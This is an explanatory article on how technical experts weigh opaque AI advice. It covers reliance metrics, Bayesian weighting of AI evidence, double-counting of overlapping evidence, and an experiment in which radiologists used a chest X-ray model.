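# How experts in technical fields use opaque AI advice, and why they often give it the wrong weight

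## What it means to use opaque advice well or badly

Opaque advice, or black-box advice, is a recommendation from a system whose reasoning the user cannot inspect. Examples include a score for a radiologist's scan, a list of suspected bugs for a programmer, and a predicted storm track for a forecaster. Any of these may come from a neural network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find the reason for a recommendation by reading them. The expert usually makes the final decision, and so has to judge how much weight to give the advice relative to their own reading of the case.

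Reliance here means how far an expert's final decision follows the AI's advice, and an override is a final decision that goes against it. Experts under-rely on the AI when they reject or discount advice that would have improved the decision, and over-rely on it when they accept advice that makes the decision worse.

### Before modern AI

Experts were turning down mechanical advice long before neural networks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, on outcomes such as whether a parolee would stay out of jail. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and the clinicians did better in none of them. A 1966 review by Jack Sawyer added studies in which the clinicians also had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and they still did no better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl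 reached the same conclusion in 1989 from a much larger literature. Most of the formulas were simple weighted sums, so opacity can hardly explain why clinicians were slow to adopt them.

The builders of medical expert systems in the 1970s worried about opacity. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, used several hundred if-then rules, and a doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied. In a survey that Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe published in 1981, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice as their most important requirement for such a program.

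Engineering psychologists found that people in cockpits and control rooms sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes neglected it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these errors misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for at least a day, until the ship ran aground, and how operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The participants were mostly lay people, so applying the finding to specialists would require further evidence.

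### Accuracy, confidence and reliance

Whether an expert uses a system well depends on several things that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of cases the AI gets right. Confidence calibration is the match between the AI's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely are correct. Calibrated reliance means that the expert gives the advice more weight where it is more likely to be right and adds something new, and less weight elsewhere.

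Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose an AI is right on 85 cases in 100 and reports 85% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the 15 errors. If it reported 99% confidence in every answer instead, it would be just as accurate but badly calibrated. An expert who had learned to read that 99% as 85% could still rely on the system sensibly.

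Not knowing how a model works is also different from not knowing how often it is right. A doctor may know a blood test's error rate precisely without understanding the chemistry behind it. A programmer who has read every line of a new bug-finding script may still have no idea how often it misses bugs. The word "opaque" is used both for systems with a long record on cases like the expert's own and for systems with no such record.

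Advice can be opaque simply because a system merges several assessments into one output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that assesses used-car prices from photographs and from technical specifications, then combines the two assessments. A buyer normally cannot tell whether they agreed, but could still know how often the combined output had been right before.

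An expert can often judge when to defer to a model without seeing how it works. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists several possible grounds for that decision. A track record alone supports only a blanket policy of following whichever party is usually better, which can never beat that party. Features of the case let the expert be more selective. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. The expert can also use the recommendation itself. If a system almost never raises a false alarm, the expert can accept its positive findings and spend the time scrutinising its negative ones. Some answers can also be checked directly, such as a path drawn through a maze, which anyone can trace regardless of how the program found it.

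Trust differs from reliance and is a poor proxy for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as whether people act on the advice. The two are somewhat related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on a system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can also distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

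### Four outcomes and two rates

Advice is right or wrong, and the expert accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adoption | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

The table is only informative where the expert's own first answer differed from the AI's. If both said "fracture" and the final report says "fracture", nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, therefore leave such cases out, following a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. From the rest they compute two rates:

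- The rate of adopting correct advice: of the cases where the expert's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the share in which the expert switched.
- The rate of keeping a correct judgement: of the cases where the expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the share in which the expert stayed put.

Ideally, adoption and keeping are both 100%. Either one alone is easy to achieve, since an expert who always follows the AI scores 100% on adoption and zero on keeping, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

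Many studies use an older convention that scores every case, including ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Under that convention, an expert whose initial wrong answer matches the AI's counts as over-reliant, even though the AI didn't change their answer. But a wrong AI may reassure a wavering expert who would otherwise have looked again, and the two rates miss this because they drop these cases.

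They also require a record of what the expert thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one. In a workplace where the AI's mark appears on the scan as it opens, there is no first answer to compare with. (Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants or crowd workers, so this literature says less about experts than its size suggests.)

### One hundred cases

An example shows why the two rates matter. Suppose an expert and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 80, and 70 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 20, and because the questions are yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 15 of these and the expert on 5. Alone, the expert scores 70 + 5 = 75 and the AI scores 70 + 15 = 85.

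The expert now sees the AI's answers and chooses between the two answers in each case. This can't correct the 10 shared errors, so the highest possible score is 90. The score depends on how the expert resolves the 20 disagreements. Experts A and B both start from these same first answers, and both override the AI five times. Expert A overrides it in exactly the five disagreements where the AI is wrong, while Expert B overrides it in five where it is right and accepts its answer in all five where it is wrong. The table compares their results with those of the two blanket policies.

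| | Overrides | Final score | Correct advice adopted | Correct own answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 85 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Expert A | 5 | 90 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Expert B | 5 | 80 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Always override | 20 | 75 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

A and B have the same override rate, but their scores are ten points apart. A hospital that logged only overrides would see no difference between them. The usual behavioural measures don't distinguish them either. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. A and B both agree with the AI in 95 of 100 final decisions, and both switch in 15 of 20 initial disagreements.

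Each override of a wrong recommendation adds a point to the AI's score of 85, and each override of a right one subtracts a point. Overriding therefore raises the score only when the expert can pick cases on which the AI is wrong more than half the time. This is hard because the AI is wrong on only a quarter of the disagreements. Five overrides chosen at random from these disagreements would lower the expected score to 82.5.

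The gap can be much wider than ten points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose users follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could range from 33.3%, if they override only correct advice, to 100%, if they override every error.

Final accuracy is a better guide than the override rate, but Mishra and colleagues note that it does not identify the fault either. An expert who never overrides the AI scores 85 and may not even be looking at the cases. An expert who looks at the cases but guesses, overriding the AI four times and being right twice, also scores 85.

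*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these faults. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is 75% for both A and B. Discrimination loss is how far a person's score falls below what a perfectly rational person with the same reliance level would have scored, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is the gap between that benchmark and the best attainable score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. If 90 was attainable, Expert B's ten lost points are all discrimination loss, because B followed the AI as often as the best expert would have. The expert who never overrides loses five points, all from following too often. Telling B to "trust the AI more" might raise the score a little, but B's main problem is recognising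 which recommendations are bad.

### Good decisions and good results

All this assumes that the five errors were recognisable. If nothing in the files distinguished them from the other disputed recommendations, the best strategy was to accept all 20, which would give a score of 85. Expert A's score is some evidence that the errors were recognisable, because someone choosing five of the 20 cases at random would pick all five errors about once in 15,500 attempts. A score of 86 would be much weaker evidence, because an expert who overrode five cases at random would score above 85 about one time in fourteen.

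Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether a person's reliance on advice is appropriate. Judged by outcome, reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Judged by strategy, it is appropriate when the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what is known at the time. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which the AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A bank officer who followed the advice both times was right to do so once and wrong once if judged by outcome, even though the officer had no way to tell the cases apart.

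Judging a decision by whether the strategy behind it was sound, given each party's chances of being right, is hard to argue with as a standard for individual cases. A person who is 60% accurate and follows a 99.999% accurate system into one of its rare errors has not acted foolishly. But this standard requires someone to estimate both parties' chances beforehand, and those chances are often what is in dispute, whereas outcomes can be counted. Luck evens out over many cases, so a good strategy should show up in the outcome rates, but a single override that turned out well or badly proves very little.

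### Weight on advice

Many expert judgements are numbers, such as a dose, a temperature or a completion date, and there an expert can go part of the way towards the advice. The standard measure is the weight on advice, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives as:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take 40 days, the AI estimates 60, and the engineer settles on 45. The weight is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25, so the engineer has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 0.5 means the expert split the difference, and 1 means the expert adopted the advice. If the AI had also estimated 40 days, the formula would divide by zero, so the weight can't be calculated when the advice matches the expert's initial estimate.

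In experiments on advice-taking, the average weight given to advice is typically about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. An average of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice in full while the other seven ignore it.

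One explanation for the low figure is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own looks better supported. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among several mechanisms, along with a tendency to stick close to one's first number. Human advisers who state only a conclusion are opaque too, and psychologists were studying how people discount such advice well before the opacity of neural networks became a concern.

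Whether 0.25 was a good weight depends on the case, just as five overrides could be excellent or terrible. If the repair takes 58 days, the engineer's estimate of 45 is off by 13 days, while the AI's would have been off by two. If it takes 44 days, the engineer's estimate is off by only one. The engineer has to choose the weight before knowing the outcome, based on their judgment of how accurate their own estimates of such repairs have been and how accurate the AI's are.

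## The correct weight for an opaque recommendation, and two ways to miss it

The engineer estimating a repair had to choose a weight by judgment. But for yes-or-no questions that the expert and the AI can both answer with probabilities, probability theory gives the correct weight. It depends on how strong the AI's evidence is and how much of it the expert has already taken into account.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

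The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia puts the odds at 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. If an AI flags 90% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is uninformative, and a ratio below 1 makes the condition less likely.

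Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that the expert's view and the AI's evidence become two numbers to add up:

new log-odds = expert's log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output, given what the expert already knows

On this scale a 50% probability is zero, evidence for the condition is positive, and evidence against it is negative. The closing phrase, "given what the expert already knows", means the likelihood ratio must describe how the AI behaves on cases that look the same to the expert as this one.

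*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the correct weight depends on whether the AI adds to what the expert already knows. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI work from unrelated evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor saw, the probability stays at 6.5%. The AI's output looks the same in both cases, and if the system is opaque, the doctor may be unable to tell which one applies.

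### Weights on the AI and on oneself

People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. In 1980 the economist David Grether described their departures from it by attaching a weight to each term. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same idea to experts who receive AI predictions:

new log-odds = b × AI's log-likelihood ratio + d × expert's own log-odds

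A correct reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, so the expert gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. Automation bias means b is larger than d. Because both definitions compare b with d, an expert with b = d = 0.5 shows neither error but is too unsure about everything.

In signal dependence neglect, the expert puts the wrong likelihood ratio into the formula, using the ratio for the AI's output in general instead of the ratio among cases that look like this one. An expert can make this mistake even with perfect weights, or combine it with automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues found the combination in an experiment with professional radiologists, and estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

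The weight b differs from the weight on advice in the previous section, which measures how far someone moves towards the adviser's answer. Evidence adds up, so the correct answer can be higher or lower than both opinions. Suppose a condition is present in half of all cases, and an expert and an AI with unrelated evidence each put the probability that it is present in a particular case at 70%. The correct combined probability is 84%, but an expert who averages the two opinions stays at 70% whatever weight they use.

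### Giving independent evidence too little weight

In this example, an expert puts the probability of a disease at 20% and then receives independent AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The table compares the correct calculation with the one the radiologists' weights imply.

| | Expert's part | AI's part | New log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights (b = 1, d = 1) | −1.39 | +2.20 | +0.81 | 69% |
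| Radiologists' weights (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | −1.22 | +0.57 | −0.65 | 34% |

Whether the difference matters depends on what the expert does with the probability. Treating the patient is better when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 50%. The correct reasoner then treats the patient, while the underweighting expert makes the same decision they would have made without the AI and doesn't treat. If a missed case were twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 33%, and the underweighting expert would also treat, since their estimate of 34% is just above it.

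The underweighting expert gained nothing from the AI here but lost nothing either. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally when b is below 1, d equals 1 and the expert accounts for overlap. Such an expert always moves in the right direction and stops short of the correct answer. If the move carries them across the threshold for action, the correct answer must lie across it too. Every decision that the AI changes is therefore one that a correct reasoner would also have changed. (The claim is about the best decision given the evidence, not about each patient's outcome.)

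Overweighting has no such guarantee. If the same expert starts at 20% and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct answer is 43%, which is below a 50% threshold for treatment. With b = 2, the expert arrives at 69% and treats a patient they would otherwise have correctly left untreated.

The guarantee can also fail when d differs from 1, if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed case, so that the threshold for acting is 90%, and the expert starts at 91%. The AI adds weak evidence in favour, with a ratio of 1.2. The correct answer is 92%, but the radiologists' weights give 89%, so the expert no longer acts. Because d is below 1, the expert becomes less sure of their own reading after seeing the AI's advice, even though the advice supports it. When the two errors are equally bad, this can't happen as long as b is no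 larger than d, because the threshold is then zero on the log-odds scale and shrinking the expert's own log-odds never moves them across it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose an expert sees a shadow on a scan and puts the probability of disease at 80%. An AI then gives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the signal is based only on the same shadow. Among scans with that shadow, the AI gives this signal equally often whether or not the disease is present. The likelihood ratio given what the expert already knows is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 80%. An expert who treats the signal as new evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%.

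If the treatment is an operation that makes sense only above 90%, the advice has now caused a mistake. Before seeing the advice, the expert was right not to operate. The AI made no error, so an audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Ignoring overlap can also lead an expert to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a well-calibrated AI reports 30% for a scan with a conspicuous shadow. Because 30% is above the 15% base rate, the report on its own is evidence for the condition. But if the AI usually reports about 60% for scans with such a shadow, something else in this scan must have lowered its estimate. An expert who has already raised their own estimate because of the shadow should therefore lower it on seeing the 30%, but one who ignores the overlap will raise it further.

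Underweighting the advice reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the expert at 80% who double-counts the shadow goes to 83% instead of 94%. But Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive b and d, and however serious each of the two kinds of wrong decision is, an expert who ignores overlap will meet some combinations of evidence on which the advice makes the decision worse.

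### When informative advice hurts on average

AI advice can go wrong in some cases without doing harm overall. To assess the overall effect, Amin and colleagues split the benefit of the advice into two parts. The first is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from adding the AI's output to the expert's own information. The second is a penalty, subtracted from the first, for how far the expert's actual use of the output departs from perfect use. Advice hurts on average when the penalty is larger than the improvement.

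Their model covers numerical estimates scored by squared error. The expert and the AI each average a set of equally informative cues, and some cues are in both sets. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the expert already has. The expert knows how accurate each estimate is on its own but treats the two as independent.

Suppose the expert has ten cues and the AI has five, four of which the expert also has. Suppose also that general background knowledge is worth another ten cues. In the model's units, the expert's expected squared error without the AI is 0.500. Using the AI's estimate perfectly would lower it to 0.493, a small gain because the AI has only one new cue. An expert who double-counts the four shared cues has an expected error of 0.528, which is worse than without the AI.

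In general, when the overlap is below one half, advice helps on average even if the expert ignores the overlap, no matter how weak the AI is. Above one half, the AI has to be strong enough to make up for the double-counting, and the required strength rises with the overlap. In the example, the overlap is 80%, so the AI would need more than 12 cues before its advice helped. An AI with that many cues would be more accurate alone than the expert, whether or not the expert used its advice.

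A more capable AI can be just as redundant. Amin and colleagues show that if a new version draws more cues at random from the same pool of records, the share of its cues that the expert already knows stays about the same. That share changes when the AI gains access to a different kind of data, or when the expert starts looking at different things.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the argument to yes-or-no decisions and also let the expert discount the AI's advice. Discounting protects an expert who ignores overlap. At full weight, as in the earlier model, a weak AI lowers accuracy once the expert already has more than half of its evidence. This limit rises as the weight falls. Kong and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.285 from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o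 or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker language model. At that weight, the limit is about 86%.

Underweighting gives this protection but sacrifices some accuracy when the AI is good. Kong and colleagues calculate that a better-chosen weight would have added about 2.6 percentage points to the accuracy of people working with GPT-4o, and almost nothing for those with Llama. But AI help had already raised accuracy by 21 points, so underweighting lost only a small part of the benefit.

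These models take the expert's own evidence as fixed, but in practice a doctor who sees an AI's output can still decide whether to order a test. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice can then lead even someone who weighs all evidence correctly to make worse decisions. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps mild ones, and harms patients with a third condition. Without the AI, the doctor investigates before choosing. The AI's advice can make the doctor sure enough to stop investigating and so miss information that would have improved the choice. The doctor is still better off by their own reckoning, because the saved effort outweighs the loss, but the patient gets a worse decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen only when there are at least three possible states, not when there are just two, such as diseased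 and healthy.

### When discounting is reasonable

Measuring b requires knowing the AI's true likelihood ratio. The expert often doesn't know it, so a weight that looks too low to the researcher may be correct given what the expert knows.

Suppose an AI flagged 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones in the published trials, a ratio of 9. The expert's hospital uses a different scanner, and the expert thinks it equally likely that the AI works as advertised there or that it flags half of all scans regardless of disease. Averaging the two possibilities, the expert should expect it to flag 70% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones. That is a ratio of 2.3, so a flag should raise the expert's estimate of the chance of disease from 20% to 37%. A researcher who knew that the AI worked as advertised on the new scanner would expect an estimate of 69% and conclude that the expert showed automation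 neglect. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the errors they measure come from faulty reasoning or from correct reasoning based on mistaken beliefs about the AI.

This defence works only to the extent that the expert's doubt about the AI is justified, and opacity alone doesn't justify it. An expert who has seen the AI's results on several hundred scans from the same machine can no longer reasonably put the chance of a complete failure at 50%.

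Uncertainty about overlap is harder to resolve, because published accuracy figures don't measure overlap. In the double-counting example, the correct answer was 80% if the AI had only restated the shadow, and would have been 94% if its evidence had been entirely new. If the AI's signal had combined two independent clues, each with a ratio of 2, and the expert had already used one of them, the correct answer would have been 89%. An expert who can't tell which case applies has good reason to choose a figure between 80% and 94%. The ideal remedy would be a record of how often the AI is right in cases where the expert had the same first impression, but few experts have one.

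Experts often have contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the AI never received. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opaque patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely, but an AI given only the image can't take the cough into account. The formula doesn't imply that the expert should discount the AI for lacking this information. The cough changes the expert's own log-odds, and the AI's evidence from the image still counts in full if it is independent of the cough.

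Context justifies a discount when it changes what the AI's output means. If the doctor knows that the patient has a surgical scar that the AI tends to misclassify as a tumour, a flag on that spot has a ratio near 1. The right discount therefore varies from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people instead average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. They would then give the AI too much weight for the patient with the scar and too little for everyone else.

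When one kind of mistake is worse than another, an expert who trusts an AI can look as if they don't. Suppose an AI recommends surgery whenever it finds disease more likely than not, and that unnecessary surgery is four times as bad as a missed case. Surgery is then justified only if the probability of disease is above 80%. An expert who gives the AI full weight and puts the probability at 69% should still decline. If the patient turns out to have the disease, the expert will appear in a log of overrides as having rejected correct advice, even though they believed the AI's evidence and disagreed only about whether it justified surgery.

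### An experiment with advice of unknown accuracy

Some advice comes with no likelihood ratio. Someone who sees only a "high risk" alert can't tell how often such alerts are right, and can't apply Bayes' rule without that information. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, propose a simpler rule. The person finds the belief closest to their own that is compatible with the message, then moves part of the way there, depending on how much they trust the source.

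*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this rule against the log-odds formula. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice.) Its 377 participants were US residents on the survey platform Prolific, not experts. Each looked at 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and gave the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the probability. Participants could earn a $6 bonus for accurate probabilities, both before and after the advice.

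The researchers told about half of the participants nothing about the AI. They told the others that it was right about 76% of the time, correctly recognised 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21, and used only the photograph.

The AI was right on 76.3% of the photographs. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, so they would have done much better by copying the AI. In 78.6% of cases they didn't change their answer. They showed automation neglect, as fitting the log-odds formula gave a weight of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the participant's own view.

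Within those averages, participants underreacted to the AI when they were unsure, overreacted when it contradicted a confident answer, and barely moved when it confirmed one. Based on the AI's error rates, the message "More likely Over 21" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.75 if one ignores overlap. By that standard, someone at 45% should go up 24 points, to 69%, but participants just below 50% moved only about 8 points. Someone at 10% should go up to only 23%, but participants who had said 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%.

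The log-odds formula captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how people revised their answers, while the rule from Dominiak and colleagues captured 91% with a single adjustable number. Under the fitted rule, people ignore a message that agrees with them and otherwise move 56% of the way towards 50%. At least for advice given as a bare verdict, a single value of b is therefore a rough summary at best. Radiologists who see an AI's probabilities may behave differently.

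Telling people the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how they used it. This is some evidence against the idea that people discount AI advice only because they don't know how good it is. It isn't strong evidence, because participants who weren't told the accuracy guessed 67% on average, not far below the truth, and those who were told it estimated only 68% when asked afterwards.

The accuracy figures also did not determine the correct weight, as Kovach and colleagues point out. Participants and the AI judged the same photograph, so a participant would have needed to know how often the AI was right about faces that had given the participant the same impression. Their errors were probably related, but only modestly. Participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of the judgements, compared with about 56% expected if their errors were unrelated.

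Participants who rated the AI as more accurate moved further towards its advice, and those who were more confident in their own first answers moved less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. Better accuracy figures can correct a mistaken view of the AI, but experts who overrate their own judgement will underuse it even if they know exactly how accurate it is.

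## Experiments in which experts give AI advice too little weight

The people who judged ages from photographs were not specialists, and specialists usually have better reasons to prefer their own view. Testing whether specialists still underweight good advice requires recording their judgments with and without it. Agarwal and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, which produced the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 in the previous section.

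### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. For each possible condition, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

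Radiologists saw the X-ray in every case. Depending on the case, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which did not use the history. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of the AI's probabilities and the history separately.

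The best comparison is between one radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without the AI, but a radiologist may remember the first reading. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to deal with this:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each combination of information, and never saw a patient twice.
- The 33 Vietnamese radiologists read 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
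- Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

The three designs gave similar results. The two-week gap seems to have worked, because the Vietnamese radiologists moved towards the AI's figure when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Participants knew a fair amount about the AI. Before starting, they read how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists, saw its output on 50 example cases, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities, but the bonus made no significant difference to the results.

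Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the judgement of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. The specialists read every case with both the X-ray and the history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with experienced specialists, who could be wrong. The findings held under several other standards, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases. The specialists saw the history and the AI didn't, so the standard, if anything, put the AI at a disadvantage.

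By this standard the AI was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its reading and a radiologist's would have scored 0.88.

Seeing the AI's output narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But on average it brought them no closer to the specialists' verdicts, and their readings took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%, so they could use extra information, at least of a kind they work with every day.

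### Gains and losses that cancelled out

The average effect of zero combines large effects in both directions. Seeing the AI's output made the radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a condition close to zero, and less accurate when it put the probability in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, but it reduced accuracy among those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

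Underweighting alone can't produce this pattern, because it only reduces the benefit of the advice. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the radiologists were also ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

The radiologists ignored considerable overlap between the AI's information and their own. Even among cases where the specialists had found nothing, the radiologists' unaided probabilities were higher when the AI's were higher, which suggests that the same features of the image misled both. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it led the radiologists to raise their own probabilities on average, when they should have lowered them. This is the same error as in the earlier example of the conspicuous shadow.

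To estimate the weights, the researchers needed to know what a correct reasoner would have concluded from each pair of readings, so they trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's output and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They then fitted three versions of the updating formula to the radiologists' behaviour. The version that ignores overlap fitted far better than the two that allow for it (a misfit score of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27), and it gives b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The other two versions also show automation neglect, with b at 0.25 and 0.53 and d at about 1.

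Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how ignoring overlap would change a radiologist's estimate. For each group, the table shows how much the AI's advice changed the radiologists' error, and how much it would have changed the error if they had used it correctly. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, and it averaged about 22 percentage points.

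| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by group size, the average error barely changed, rising by about 0.2 points. Correct use of the AI advice would have reduced it by almost 8 points, or about a third.

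This table and the result about confident radiologists both sort cases by the radiologist's unaided reading, which varies from day to day. A radiologist who says 3% on one occasion will tend to give a less extreme probability on the next, with or without an AI, so this variation could explain part of the apparent harm to confident radiologists. Splitting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem and shows the same mixture of help and harm.

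The clearest gains came from cases where the AI's estimate was near zero and the radiologists lowered their own. This counts against another possible explanation, that radiologists are afraid of missing something. A radiologist worried about being sued might let the AI raise their estimate but never lower it.

Results varied considerably among radiologists, and 48% did better with the AI than without it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically, which fits the earlier suggestion that overconfidence is a large part of the problem.

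Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. They calculated the cheapest arrangement for airspace opacity, counting $10 for each radiologist's reading and a range of possible costs for a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should read nearly every case. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's figure. These recommendations depend on the mistakes radiologists make in combining the evidence, which training might reduce. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, only 21% of cases would go to the AI alone even with a miss costing $10,000, and radiologists using the AI would handle most of the rest.

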